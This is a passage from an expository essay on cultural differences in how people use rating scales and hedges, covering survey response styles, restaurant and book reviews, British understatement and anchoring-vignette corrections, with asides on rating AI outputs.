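Villar estimated the size of these effects using the International Social Survey Programme, in which research teams in more than 40 countries ask national samples the same questions, on a different topic each year. In the 2004 survey, on citizenship, ten extra years of schooling were associated with an end-point share about 1.7 percentage points lower, and fifty extra years of age with a share about 3 points higher. People's shares typically differed from their national average by about 22 points, so age and schooling would hardly help to predict someone's style.

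The direction of these effects also changed with the topic. More educated people gave fewer extreme answers about social inequality, national identity and citizenship, but more about the environment and about family and gender roles. Women gave slightly fewer end-point answers than men on most topics, but about 4 points more on family and gender roles, probably because many women had stronger opinions about statements that concerned women. Villar repeated the analysis for three of the years, including the one on gender roles, with the ten least related questions and got similar results. A measure of response style can evidently still reflect people's opinions even when its questions barely correlate, at least when the questions share a topic.

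Personality may matter more than cultural values in how people use rating scales. *Personality, culture and extreme response style* (Klar, Costello and colleagues, 2022) compared ten statistical models of answers from 173,075 participants in an online personality project. Models that included personality traits fitted better than models with cultural values alone. Openness to experience had the strongest relationship with extreme responding, though every effect was small.

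Part of this result could be circular, because personality questionnaires usually consist of rating scales, so a habit of choosing end points can affect the trait scores as well as the measure of response style. The comparison was also somewhat biased against culture as an explanation. Each person had an individual personality score but shared a cultural score with everyone else in the country, and the researchers could not tell who had migrated or belonged to a subculture.

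### Between countries and within them

The classic comparison is Chen, Lee and Stevenson's *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995). It analysed 5,162 high school students' answers to 57 questions on seven-point scales. Of these students, 944 were from Sendai in Japan, 1,357 from Taipei in Taiwan, 687 from Edmonton and Calgary in Canada, and 2,174 from the Minneapolis area and Fairfax County in the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the Canadian and American students. The American students chose the extremes more often than the other three groups.

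Chen and colleagues call these differences small, and allowing for them generally did not change which country had the higher average on a question. This is reassuring only for some kinds of question. A steep slope exaggerates both approval and disapproval, so the exaggerations cancel out in the average when opinions are evenly divided. If felt intensity averages zero in each group, a group of people like Ana and a group of people like Ben will both average 3 on the five-point scale. If felt intensity averages 1.5, Ana's group will average about 4.2 and Ben's about 3.6, ignoring rounding and the limits of the scale.

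In Peterson and colleagues' 36 countries, too, extreme responding was associated with more varied answers to an attitude question, but not with a higher or lower average. Response style can matter more when nearly everybody leans the same way, as with questions about one's own virtues. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, for example, adjusting for it changed the ranking of countries.

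*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022) summarises Harzing's 26-country survey, published in 2006, which found a more varied pattern than a contrast between East Asia and North America. People in northern and western Europe agreed less than people in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japan had the least agreement, the most disagreement and the most midpoint answers of all 26 countries. People in China and Hong Kong also favoured the midpoint and avoided the extremes, but they disagreed little. Malaysia and India showed nearly the reverse of the Chinese pattern, and Taiwan was in between.

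People within a country also differ in how they use rating scales. Malaysians of Chinese descent generally had a response style between that of Malays and that of people in China and Hong Kong.

Villar's results let us compare the differences between countries with the differences between people in the same country. The table gives the average end-point share for each year's survey, followed by two standard deviations calculated from Villar's variance estimates. The first shows how far a country typically is from the international average, and the second shows how far a person typically is from their own country's average.

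| Topic and year | Average end-point share | Spread between countries | Spread within countries | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social inequality (1999) | 31% | 12 points | 22 points | 24% |
| Environment (2000) | 22% | 8 points | 18 points | 16% |
| Family and gender roles (2002) | 30% | 13 points | 20 points | 29% |
| National identity (2003) | 26% | 8 points | 20 points | 14% |
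| Citizenship (2004) | 21% | 8 points | 22 points | 12% |

To see what this means for individuals, take a country one standard deviation above the average in 2003 and another one standard deviation below it. Their average end-point shares would be about 34 and 18 per cent, which is a considerable gap. Yet if you picked one person at random from each country, the person from the more moderate country would have the higher share nearly three times in ten. (This assumes bell-shaped distributions, which is only roughly true of shares that cannot fall below zero.)

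Other large studies had similar results. *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, by He, Bartram and colleagues, used later rounds of the same survey programme, with 184,433 participants from 26 countries. Differences between countries accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in extreme answers, 10 per cent in midpoint answers and 6 per cent in acquiescence. Smith and colleagues report higher figures, from 25 to 28 per cent, but recruited participants through researchers' social networks, community groups and students' relatives. Some of the differences between their cultural groups may therefore reflect who was available in each place.

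It is less certain whether whole countries have a general tendency to agree. *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research* (Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues, 2009) collected average scores from many countries on unrelated questionnaires, on subjects such as anxiety, self-esteem and commitment to an employer. If people in some countries tended to agree with everything, those countries should have scored high on all the questionnaires, but the average correlation between questionnaires was only about 0.10. An earlier comparison of seven large surveys, which Smith and colleagues describe, found correlations between 0.5 and 0.7 for most of them.

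Both figures are open to question. Anxious people tend to have low self-esteem, so real differences in feelings between countries could move the anxiety and self-esteem scores in opposite directions and hide a tendency to agree. The seven surveys had no reversed statements, so people in countries that really endorsed more of the values would seem more inclined to agree with any statement. A small general tendency to agree seems likely, but its size is unclear.

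### What the labels contribute

Some of the gap between countries comes from the scales themselves, because translators may add, drop or replace the intensifiers and hedges in the labels. The English version of the International Social Survey Programme's scale runs from "strongly agree" through "agree" and "neither agree nor disagree" to "strongly disagree". In Danish the second step was "delvis enig" ("partly agree"), and in Czech it was "spíše souhlasím" ("rather agree"). The German version used "stimme eher zu" ("rather agree") in 1999 and 2000, and "stimme zu" ("agree") from 2002 to 2004. The Australian version in 1999 used "Yes!!", "Yes", "??", "No" and "No!!".

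If the label next to the end point is worded more weakly, more people should choose the end point. Someone who simply agrees with a statement can choose "agree" on the English scale, but on the Danish scale "partly agree" is too weak and the only stronger answer is the end point. A Dane may then look more extreme than an English speaker even though the two have the same opinion and the same way of expressing it.

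Villar found that people chose end points more often in countries where the label had a weakening modifier. This held in all five years, with a gap that ranged from about 8 to about 30 percentage points. Of all the factors Villar tested, including education, age and national culture, only the label had a consistent effect in every year. Differences in labels accounted for 28 to 67 per cent of the variation between countries in extreme responding.

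The upper figure is probably too high. Only six to eight countries used the modified label in any one year, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Villar also had to leave out countries with unusual labels when estimating the effect, so the variation before and after the adjustment comes from slightly different sets of countries. But a 2008 experiment that Villar describes supports the general point. A survey's Spanish translation had turned "pretty happy", the middle answer between "very happy" and "not too happy", into plain "feliz" ("happy"). People chose "very happy" more often when the middle answer had its modifier.

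The labels had no consistent effect on midpoint answers, so they cannot explain the preference for the middle of the scale that Chen and colleagues and Harzing found in East Asia. They also did not affect acquiescence.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the lasting difference in end-point use is between people who live in the same country. In the 2003 survey, the variance in end-point share was 0.0062 between countries and 0.0384 within them, so country accounted for 14 per cent of the total. With only 29 questions, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0066 within countries. If half of the remaining 0.0318 is lasting, as in the German panel, then lasting differences within countries have a variance of about 0.016, and country's share rises to 28 per cent. Adjusting for labels reduces the variance between countries to 0.0021 and country's share to 12 per cent.

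### Explaining the differences

Individualism is the most popular cultural explanation for extreme responding. People who value standing out are thought to express their opinions more forcefully than people who value harmony. In Chen and colleagues' data, students who endorsed individualism used the extremes more and the midpoint less within each of the four groups. This is better evidence than a difference between countries, which could have many causes. But if most students leaned towards agreeing with the statements about individualism, those with steep slopes would have agreed more strongly and so looked more individualistic.

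Studies comparing countries conflict on whether people in individualistic countries give more extreme answers. Smith and colleagues describe a study of business managers in 38 nations that found more extreme answers in individualistic countries. In national samples from 26 countries, He and colleagues found fewer. Villar found no reliable effect of individualism in any of the five years studied.

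One reason for the conflict may be that "individualism" covers several things. Smith and colleagues split it into parts and found that people gave more extreme answers if they saw themselves as self-reliant, consistent across situations and different from others, which fits the usual explanation. But people who felt closely connected to others also gave more extreme answers, and a desire for harmony did not make people more moderate. A national score for individualism combines these parts, and it also tends to be higher in rich countries, which differ from poor ones in schooling and much else.

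Wealth and schooling seem to matter in their own right. A study by He and colleagues found more extreme answers in countries with lower life expectancy, education and income, and among less educated people within countries. They suggest that educated people prefer more nuanced opinions.

Language also affects how people use rating scales. In the 2006 study, Harzing found that people used the middle of the scale more when the questionnaire was in English, and the extremes more when it was in their native language. The better their English was, the more extreme their answers were. A likely reason is that people hold back when they are unsure what a word implies, so someone who rates in a second language may seem more reserved than they would in their first.

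Harzing's later work suggests that confidence about the subject has a similar effect. Participants rated whether certain ways of behaving at work were typically Australian or Chinese, and those who had studied differences between national cultures gave more extreme answers. Their knowledge made no such difference when they rated how good an employee who behaved that way would be. A mild rating can therefore reflect uncertainty, as "I think" does in a written remark, though perhaps more on questions of fact than of merit.

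Researchers have long disagreed about whether these differences in style are error. On the traditional view, style has nothing to do with what a questionnaire is meant to measure, so researchers should prevent it or remove it from the scores. The opposing view is that a person's use of a scale is a form of communication, as real as a loud voice or a modest manner. In an analogy from He and colleagues, style is like a volume button that turns all of a person's answers up or down.

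To test this, the researchers needed a measure of personality that response styles could not distort. They used a questionnaire that asked people which statements in a small group were most and least like them, which left no end points to favour and no statement to agree with out of habit. They compared average scores for 39 countries, based on 113,480 working adults, with the response styles of national samples. Extreme answers and a wish to look good, as opposed to midpoint answers, were more common in countries where people described themselves as competitive and fond of facts and figures, and less common where people described themselves as modest, democratic and sociable.

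The design rules out the most obvious artefact, and the communication view predicts the link with modesty. But the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because the study compares a few dozen national averages. The researchers tested 32 traits against several measures of response style, which is enough comparisons that a few would look significant by chance. They also measured personality and response style in different people. Standard personality questionnaires did not produce the same pattern.

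Differences in how strongly people answer do not seem to be limited to opinion surveys. *Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) examined the answers of 152,514 people in 22 countries to factual questions. The differences between countries resembled those that earlier research had found for attitudes. Some of these differences could reflect the facts, since "never" is an end point of the scale and may also be the correct answer. But it would be a coincidence if the facts varied between countries in the same way as the opinions.

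If response style is a form of communication, correcting scores for it may also remove something real. One researcher and his colleagues advise against this correction when measuring traits such as competitiveness, which seem to go with the style. But explanations for moderate answers include both modesty and education, so a country or person with few end-point answers may have a low slope, mild opinions or both.

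## Do the same differences appear when people write in their own words?

Questionnaires offer a few fixed answers, and someone who avoids "strongly agree" might still write forcefully. Restaurant reviews are a convenient way to test this because most contain both a star rating and free text. Academic book reviews show in more detail how people soften criticism and praise.

### Stars and words in restaurant reviews

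*A Sentiment Analysis of Star-rating* (Wan and Nakayama, 2022) compared reviews of Japanese restaurants in three countries: about 77,000 in English from the United States, 55,000 in Japanese from Japan and 89,000 in Chinese from China. The American and Japanese reviews came from Yelp, and the Chinese reviews came from Dianping, a similar site. The averages and standard deviations in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

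| | One star | Five stars | Either end | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | 41% | 50% | 3.85 | 1.28 |
| Japan | 1% | 31% | 32% | 3.99 | 0.87 |
| China | 5% | 54% | 59% | 4.21 | 1.08 |

Japanese reviewers used the ends of the scale least, as Japanese respondents usually do in surveys. Which country was most extreme depends on the measure. China had the most ratings at the ends, but the American ratings were more spread out because Chinese reviewers gave many five-star ratings and relatively few one-star ratings. This pattern, which Dora also showed in the survey example, suggests a high offset, or just better restaurants, more than a steep slope.

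Wan and Nakayama then used an IBM text-analysis program to find positive and negative expressions in the reviews, and calculated how characteristic each kind was of reviews with each star rating. The score for positive expressions was highest at five stars in the American and Chinese reviews, but in the Japanese reviews it was 233 at four stars and 178 at five.

The researchers conclude that Japanese diners who feel most positive about a restaurant tend to give it four stars. They suggest a link with *kaizen*, the pursuit of continual improvement, since a reviewer who thinks no restaurant is perfect will hesitate to give a perfect score. They also note that the Tokyo restaurant in the documentary *Jiro Dreams of Sushi* was famous abroad but had only four stars on Yelp's Japanese site.

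If they are right, the text of a Japanese review can show enthusiasm that its star rating does not. However, the score, as defined, depends on how often positive expressions occur and does not distinguish "nice" from "superb". A long four-star review that praises five dishes could score higher than a five-star review of one ecstatic sentence. The *kaizen* explanation is also a guess about one country, and the study did not test it.

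Positive scores, summed across ratings from one to five stars, were 1.63 times the Japanese level in the American reviews and 1.31 times in the Chinese reviews. The gaps were larger for negative expressions, at 2.20 times the Japanese level in the American reviews and 2.48 times in the Chinese. When positive and negative scores were combined, the American and Chinese totals were almost equal. These totals are weaker evidence than they look because each score is relative to other reviews in the same collection, so if every review from a country were equally gushing, no star rating would stand out.

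The later *Online Service Sentiments in Transformative Society* (Wan, Nakayama and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese reviewers expressed more sentiments, and expressed them more intensely, than either Japanese or American reviewers. The two analyses differ on whether Chinese reviewers are more expressive than Americans, but both found them clearly more expressive than Japanese reviewers. This counts against a single "East Asian" or "collectivist" way of voicing judgments.

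Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to rising consumerism in China, which they think has raised customers' expectations. Three countries are too few to establish this, especially when one country's reviews come from a separate site. The result also contrasts with Harzing's survey, in which people in China favoured the midpoint and avoided the extremes. People from the same country can evidently seem moderate in a questionnaire and forceful in a review.

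### Why reviews are hard to compare

People choose whether to post a review, and those with strong feelings are probably more likely to do so. Wan and Nakayama describe research by Hu and colleagues on Amazon ratings of books, DVDs and videos. The ratings clustered at the top of the scale, with a smaller cluster at the bottom. When randomly selected people rated the same product, their ratings had a single peak.

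This kind of selection could produce a large gap between countries even if people express themselves in the same way. Imagine two cities, each with 1,000 diners who have the same experiences and use the stars in the same way. In each city, 250 diners would give one or five stars and 750 would give something in between. If a tenth of each group posts a review in the first city, 25 per cent of the posted ratings are one or five stars. If half of the 250 and a tenth of the 750 post in the second city, 63 per cent are. This difference is larger than the one between Japan and China, and Wan and Nakayama did not measure how many diners post in each country.

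Selection can also hide criticism. Wan and Nakayama cite research suggesting that some Japanese customers take no action after poor service because they want to avoid confrontation. Their dislike would then be missing from the reviews rather than appearing as mild criticism.

The reviews also covered different restaurants. The Japanese reviews were of restaurants in Tokyo and Osaka, the Chinese ones in Shanghai, and the American ones mainly in Phoenix and Las Vegas. Wan and Nakayama note that Japanese restaurants are considered upscale in China and the United States, so diners there may have higher expectations and bigger bills. Dianping also asks reviewers to rate four aspects of the service separately, which may make them think harder about the overall rating.

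Even the label "American" is doubtful. *Same sushi, different impressions* (Nakayama and Wan, 2019) describes the same number of English-language reviews, 76,704, as "Western", meaning North American and European. The study also found that Western and Japanese reviewers wrote about different things. Across ten common dishes, service accounted for an average of 10 per cent of the positive sentiments in Western reviews and 2 per cent in Japanese ones. The physical surroundings accounted for 11 per cent of the negative sentiments in Japanese reviews and 1 per cent in Western ones. Part of the difference in tone may therefore come from the subject, since a complaint about a cramped room may be milder than one about a rude waiter.

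The program used to detect sentiment may also distort the comparison. Wan and Nakayama used the same program for all three languages and regarded this as a consistent standard, but it may not work equally well in each. If it recognises fewer Japanese expressions, or misses praise that Japanese writers phrase indirectly, Japanese reviewers will look less expressive than they are.

These problems cast more doubt on the comparison of totals between countries than on the finding about four-star reviews. That finding comes from comparing Japanese reviews with each other, so the choice of cities or a generally weak Japanese dictionary would not produce it. It would be wrong only if something, such as brevity, distorted five-star reviews in particular.

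### Conforming to other people's ratings

A reviewer may also give a moderate rating because other people have. *Culture, Conformity, and Emotional Suppression in Online Reviews* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2016) combined restaurant reviews from Tripadvisor with measures of individualism. Reviewers from collectivist cultures were less likely to depart from the average of earlier ratings, and they expressed less emotion in their writing. Readers found both highly emotional reviews and those that stayed close to the average less helpful.

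The result for emotion is hard to reconcile with the intense Chinese reviews on Dianping. This could be because Chinese people who post on Tripadvisor are not typical Chinese diners, since Dianping had 310 million monthly visitors in 2018. China may also be a large exception to a tendency found across many countries.

The ratings result doesn't show that anyone conformed. Most restaurants average about four stars, so a person with a low slope and a typical offset will usually give a rating near the average without having looked at it.

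*Culture and Social Influence* (Chaves, 2023) separates the effect of a restaurant's displayed rating from the effect of its quality. Tripadvisor rounds a restaurant's average to the nearest half star, so an average of 4.24 appears as 4 and an average of 4.25 appears as 4.5. Restaurants just above and just below this threshold should be almost equally good. If the next reviewer rates the restaurants just above it higher, the displayed number is the likely cause.

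Chaves applied this idea to 369,457 reviews of 10,282 restaurants, by reviewers from 97 countries. Displaying an extra half star led reviewers from the least individualistic countries to give about 0.1 of a star more. The effect shrank as individualism rose, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero for reviewers from the most individualistic countries. Differences in countries' income or religion did not explain the pattern. Within Italy, reviewers from regions where people emphasize conformity and obedience more also conformed more.

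To estimate the muting, suppose a reviewer's rating is a weighted average of their own opinion and the displayed rating. If a half-star change in the displayed rating changes the reviewer's rating by 0.1 stars, the displayed rating has a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent. Someone who privately thinks a four-star restaurant deserves one star will give it 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 stars. Their slope is a fifth lower than it would be if they ignored other people's ratings.

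Japan is near the middle of the individualism scale Chaves used, with a score of 0.46 out of 1. Chaves's estimates imply that a half-star difference in the displayed average shifts a rating from such a country by 0.03 to 0.06 of a star, meaning that reviewers give the displayed average a weight of 5 to 11 per cent. On Yelp, the standard deviation of Japanese ratings was 32 per cent lower than that of American ones. Conformity therefore explains only a small part of that gap, unless people conform much more on Yelp or follow earlier reviews in ways that the displayed average does not capture.

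Chaves's data also include reviewers from different countries who ate at the same restaurants, which removes a main problem with the Yelp and Dianping comparison. In the models that compare ratings of the same restaurant, moving from the least to the most individualistic country changed the average rating by at most 0.13 stars. Differences in offset connected with individualism therefore seem small. The models do not estimate slopes, and could hardly do so for individuals with only about 1.4 reviews per person.

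Chaves points out that reviewers may conform to other people's ratings because those ratings change their judgment of the meal, or only because disagreeing in public is uncomfortable. In either case, an annotator who judges AI outputs without seeing other people's scores would have no average to follow.

### Criticism and praise in book reviews

Linguists have compared smaller numbers of texts in more detail. Itakura and Tsui, in *Criticisms in English and Japanese in Academic Writing*, read 20 English and 20 Japanese book reviews from linguistics journals and marked every criticism. They classed a criticism as direct if nothing softened it. In English, 57 of 170 criticisms (33.5 per cent) were direct, compared with 30 of 118 (25.4 per cent) in Japanese.

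The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence for it is weak. If reviewers in both languages softened criticism equally often, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats criticisms by the same reviewer as independent. The reviews differed more in the number of criticisms, averaging 8.5 in English and 5.9 in Japanese, but they may also have differed in length, and the books in quality.

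The reviewers differed more clearly in how they softened criticism. English reviewers more often put praise before a criticism, while Japanese reviewers more often used hedges. Japanese reviewers also belittled themselves or presented a fault as an opportunity for future research, which English reviewers seldom did. One Japanese reviewer introduced her complaint that a book had no index with an expression for making a superfluous remark, which literally means adding legs to a snake. She ended by asking readers to forgive her immature understanding. Another described a book's unsolved problems as "homework" for the next generation.

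Someone who looked only for negative adjectives would think the reviewers found little wrong with these books, and a reader unfamiliar with the conventions might agree. Itakura and Tsui argue that the learned vocabulary of the apologies also implied that the reviewer was an authority, so the humility doesn't mean that the reviewers lacked confidence.

*Evaluation in academic discourse*, which also analysed twenty linguistics reviews in each language, found a similar contrast in whole reviews. To build rapport, English reviewers relied more on praise, and Japanese reviewers relied more on apology and self-denigration. The paper adds that the customs of a small community, such as an academic field, can matter as well as national culture. Linguists may therefore review each other's books differently from how other people in their country review ramen.

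Softened praise is more revealing than softened criticism, because tact cannot easily explain it. *Hedging praise in English and Japanese book reviews* (Itakura, 2013) found that Japanese reviewers hedged praise more often than English reviewers did. We would expect people with a low slope to soften both praise and criticism.

The match is not exact, because Itakura's hedges include "I think" and "maybe", which weaken a reviewer's commitment to a judgment more than they soften the judgment itself. Itakura suggests that Japanese reviewers may want to avoid committing to their evaluations, while English reviewers are more willing to take responsibility for theirs. On this account, a Japanese reviewer could admire a book as much as an English reviewer does but be less willing to vouch for it.

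Chinese academic writing again differs from Japanese. Itakura and Tsui describe a 2005 study by Kong, who compared how academics writing in English and Chinese evaluated other people's ideas in research articles. The Chinese authors used more explicit language and softened it less. Kong explains this by saying that directness helps Chinese authors present themselves as members of the same group as their readers, whereas English authors keep a respectful distance. This fits the intense restaurant reviews, though the two genres have so little in common that the agreement could be a coincidence.

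Reviewers in different European languages criticize in different ways, which a scale from mild to strong does not capture well. Itakura and Tsui also mention Salager-Meyer and Alcaraz Ariza's comparison of book reviews in French, Spanish and English. French reviewers tended to write as authorities, Spanish reviewers were more sarcastic, and English reviewers presented criticisms as personal views. Sarcasm is especially hard to score because a sarcastic reviewer may use warm words to express contempt.

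### Hedges in other languages and how readers take them

Research covering more languages is mostly about how people express certainty rather than approval. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) summarises earlier linguistic work, which found that English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure", Japanese speakers routinely use weak ones such as "maybe", and German and Mandarin speakers use strong ones more often. This doesn't show that German speakers also praise or criticise more strongly.

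Rathi and colleagues also tested how readers respond to hedges. They gave bilingual people difficult trivia questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, along with the beginning of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They were more likely to rely on the answer despite the hedge when it was in Japanese than when it was translated into English, as we would expect if readers allow for how common hedging is in a language. A faithful translation can therefore change the force of a remark, because readers expect a different amount of hedging in each language.

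Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI system seemed when it used various expressions. Japanese speakers gave lower figures for the most confident expressions than speakers of any of the other languages, including German. Italian and Hindi speakers gave comparatively high figures for the least confident expressions.

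These differences could have several causes. An AI model wrote the expressions separately in each language, so the Japanese ones may really have been weaker. Or the Japanese participants may have avoided numbers near the top of the scale, as people in Japan often do in surveys. Only 7 to 10 people per language remained after the researchers excluded those whose answers looked careless. One reason for exclusion was setting the minimum confidence for a very confident expression below 40 per cent, which could also remove careful people who read strong words mildly.

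### Is British understatement real?

A well-known story from the Korean War illustrates the British reputation for understatement. In April 1951, about 650 British soldiers were defending a river crossing against some 10,000 Chinese troops. When an American general asked how they were doing, a British brigadier said things were "a bit sticky". The general did not realise they were desperate and ordered them to stay where they were. The story shows that a misjudged understatement can be disastrous, but people retell it because it fits the reputation, so it doesn't show how often British people understate things.

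Word counts from large collections of texts give the reputation some support. British writers and speakers use "a bit" to mean "rather" about 183 times per million words, compared with about 67 for Americans. They also use "very" more often, as well as "quite", which can either weaken or strengthen an adjective. Americans have their own softeners, such as "kind of" and "pretty". British people therefore seem to use more adverbs of degree in general, including some that strengthen.

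The difference may be shrinking. *Americans are ruining the British understatement*, in The Week, describes research by the linguist Paul Baker, who compared British and American English over about 80 years. Baker found that British people now use fewer softening words, such as "quite" and "rather", and fewer strengthening words, such as "frightfully". He concludes that they have become more direct, like Americans. Using fewer of both kinds of word makes British English plainer, but it does not show that British people now voice their opinions more strongly.

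According to Lancaster University (2017), where Baker works, some parts of English have also become more hyperbolic. For example, people once used "love" mostly for relatives or God but now use it for things they mildly like. A word's strength can change within a few generations, so two annotators of different ages may mean different things by "I love this answer".

Counting softeners does not measure understatement, because people often mean them literally. Someone who calls a film "a bit dull" may have found it only slightly dull. *Researching understatement in the history of English* searched historical texts for forms that often carry understatement, including negation and phrases like "a bit of a". Only a tiny fraction of the examples were understatements. Understatements became more common after 1800, which the study takes as a sign that a British preference for them developed late.

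So although "a bit" is nearly three times as common in British English, understatement may not be. Softeners have also been studied less than intensifiers. Claridge, Jonsson and Kytö (2021) call softeners a largely neglected category in *A Little Something Goes a Long Way*, a study of "little" in the records of London's Old Bailey court.

Americans recognise understatement. In *That's the understatement of the century*, Claridge found that the noun "understatement" was frequent in a large collection of American soap opera scripts, and takes this as evidence that the scriptwriters and their characters were aware of understatement. However, soap operas are fiction, and a character may point out an understatement because the remark was unusual.

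The evidence therefore gives some support to the idea of British understatement, but it mostly shows a preference for certain words. To show that British people understate more than Americans, researchers would have to compare what people say with what they feel, and a collection of texts contains only what they say.

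## How can mild wording be told apart from a mild opinion?

Ben's scores of 38, 58 and 66 out of 100 could come from strong feelings expressed mildly or from mild feelings expressed plainly. Erik, in the table, gives the same scores because he has mild feelings and expresses them plainly. Fay also gives these scores, but she likes all three answers, even the worst, and marks harshly.

| | Slope | Offset | Felt intensity for the three answers | Scores |
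|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4 | 50 | −3, 2, 4 | 38, 58, 66 |
| Erik | 10 | 50 | −1.2, 0.8, 1.6 | 38, 58, 66 |
| Fay | 10 | 30 | 0.8, 2.8, 3.6 | 38, 58, 66 |

Anyone who saw only the scores would think that the three readers agreed. Countless other combinations would give the same scores. We can multiply someone's feelings by any positive number k and divide the slope by k, or add any amount c to the feelings and lower the offset by a·c:

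s = a·u + b = (a/k)·(k·u) + b = a·(u + c) + (b − a·c)

Benjamin and colleagues call this the fundamental identification problem of scale use. Each new score adds another unknown, the feeling behind it, so every solution has to assume that something is the same for everyone.

### Rating the same imaginary people

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed that respondents use the same scale to rate themselves and several imaginary people, each described in a short passage called an anchoring vignette.

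Ben, Erik and Fay could rate how satisfied two imaginary readers were. One lost an hour to an error in a chatbot's answer, and the other got an answer that solved a problem she had struggled with for months. Suppose all three think that the first reader felt −3 and the second felt 5. We can then work out where each person's own score lies between the two vignettes:

position = (own score − score for first reader) / (score for second reader − score for first reader)

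| | First reader | Second reader | Own score for the best answer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 38 | 70 | 66 | 0.88 |
| Erik | 20 | 100 | 66 | 0.58 |
| Fay | 0 | 80 | 66 | 0.83 |

Ben liked the answer most, Fay liked it nearly as much, and Erik liked it much less, as the first table specified. The formula removes both slope and offset because they affect the vignettes the same way they affect the person's own score.

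King and colleagues also describe a simpler method that doesn't assume a straight line. It records only whether someone's own rating is below, equal to or above the rating they gave each vignette. With just two vignettes, Ben, Erik and Fay would all fall into the same category, so researchers usually need more. King and colleagues typically use five to seven.

King and colleagues tried the method in 2002 with 430 people in Mexico's comparison country, China, and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five vignettes described people without clean drinking water, ranging from Alison, whose favoured candidate was about to win an election on the issue, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. The Mexicans reported having less say than the Chinese did, but the correction reversed the order, as 40 per cent of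 the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses. The corrected order is more believable because Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party from office, but the researchers had no independent measure of political say to check it against.

The method needs two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the imaginary people. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level in each vignette, apart from random error.

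Response consistency would fail if Ben were reserved only about his own reactions. He might rate the imaginary readers 20 and 100, as Erik does, and his position would drop to 0.58. We would then mistake his modesty for a mild opinion. Vignette equivalence would fail if Ben thought that the first reader hardly minded the error (−1) and the second was only fairly pleased (3). He would rate them 46 and 62, and his position would be 1.25, so he would seem happier than the reader whose problem the chatbot had solved.

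Tests of the health vignettes in large international surveys raise doubts about equivalence. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* examined answers from 52,388 people in ten countries and 4,528 people in a separate survey. It found encouraging results for response consistency, but people from different countries and social groups seemed to see quite different levels of health in the same vignette. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* studied people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, and compared their ratings with objective measures of their mobility and cognition. Response consistency and equivalence both failed between countries, while equivalence held within some countries and failed within others.

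The two studies disagree about response consistency, but both found that equivalence fails between countries, where researchers most want to use the method. Rewriting the vignettes may not solve this. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, adding detail helps people understand a vignette in the same way, but makes it harder for them to identify with the imaginary person and so to rate that person as they would rate themselves. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried using pictures instead of text.

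### Conscientiousness in 20 countries

Vignettes can also measure response style directly. Mõttus and colleagues (2012) used them this way in *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* to study why average self-ratings of conscientiousness tend to be higher in poorer countries with shorter life expectancy. Researchers usually find the opposite pattern when they compare individuals.

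The 2,965 participants were university students in 20 countries. They formed 22 samples because the researchers treated Beijing, Changchun and Hong Kong separately. The students rated themselves on six five-point scales, one of which ran from "spontaneous, careless, thoughtless" to "cautious, reflective, careful". They then used the same scales to rate 30 imaginary people, whose conscientiousness ranged from very low to very high.

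Students who often chose the end points for half of the vignettes tended to do so for the other half too. Among ratings other than the midpoint, the share at the end points ranged from 49 per cent in Hong Kong to 72 per cent in Changchun. Translation can't explain all such differences, since students in Beijing used the same Chinese text as those in Hong Kong, but their share was 64 per cent.

Samples that used the end points more often when rating the vignettes also rated themselves as more conscientious, with a rank correlation of 0.70. A steep slope could produce this pattern, because nearly every sample's average self-rating was above the midpoint.

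To correct the national rankings, the researchers used regression to predict each sample's rank from its use of end points and midpoints, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted ranks. King and colleagues had instead placed each self-rating among the vignettes. The table shows some of the results, where rank 1 is the least conscientious and 22 the most.

| Sample | End-point share | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
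|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 49% | 9 | 20 |
| South Korea | 56% | 2 | 9 |
| Germany | 58% | 10 | 18 |
| Japan | 59% | 1 | 4 |
| United States | 67% | 13 | 12 |
| Benin | 68% | 22 | 22 |
| Malaysia | 69% | 12 | 5 |
| Burkina Faso | 71% | 21 | 15 |
| Changchun | 72% | 18 | 11 |

After correction, the correlation between conscientiousness and national income per person weakened from −0.71 to −0.33, and its correlation with life expectancy from −0.65 to −0.26. With only 22 samples, neither corrected figure is distinguishable from zero.

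The correlations would probably have shrunk even if response style had not distorted the self-ratings, so the drop does not prove that the correction worked. Respondents in poorer countries tended to choose more end points. Removing everything associated with end-point use therefore also removes some of what is associated with poverty.

The students in Burkina Faso may also really have been conscientious, and living among conscientious people might somehow lead people to choose end points. The researchers find this hard to explain, since cautious people should if anything avoid extreme judgments about strangers, but they couldn't rule it out because all their measures of conscientiousness relied on ratings. The study makes a good case that response style affects national rankings, but the corrected ranking is not necessarily the true one.

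The correction hardly affected comparisons between individuals, whose original and corrected scores correlated at 0.98. A student's use of end points predicted only about 4 per cent of the variation in self-ratings. Averaging over a sample cancels out most individual quirks but leaves the style its members share, so a habit that barely matters for one person can still distort a comparison between groups.

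### Judging by local standards

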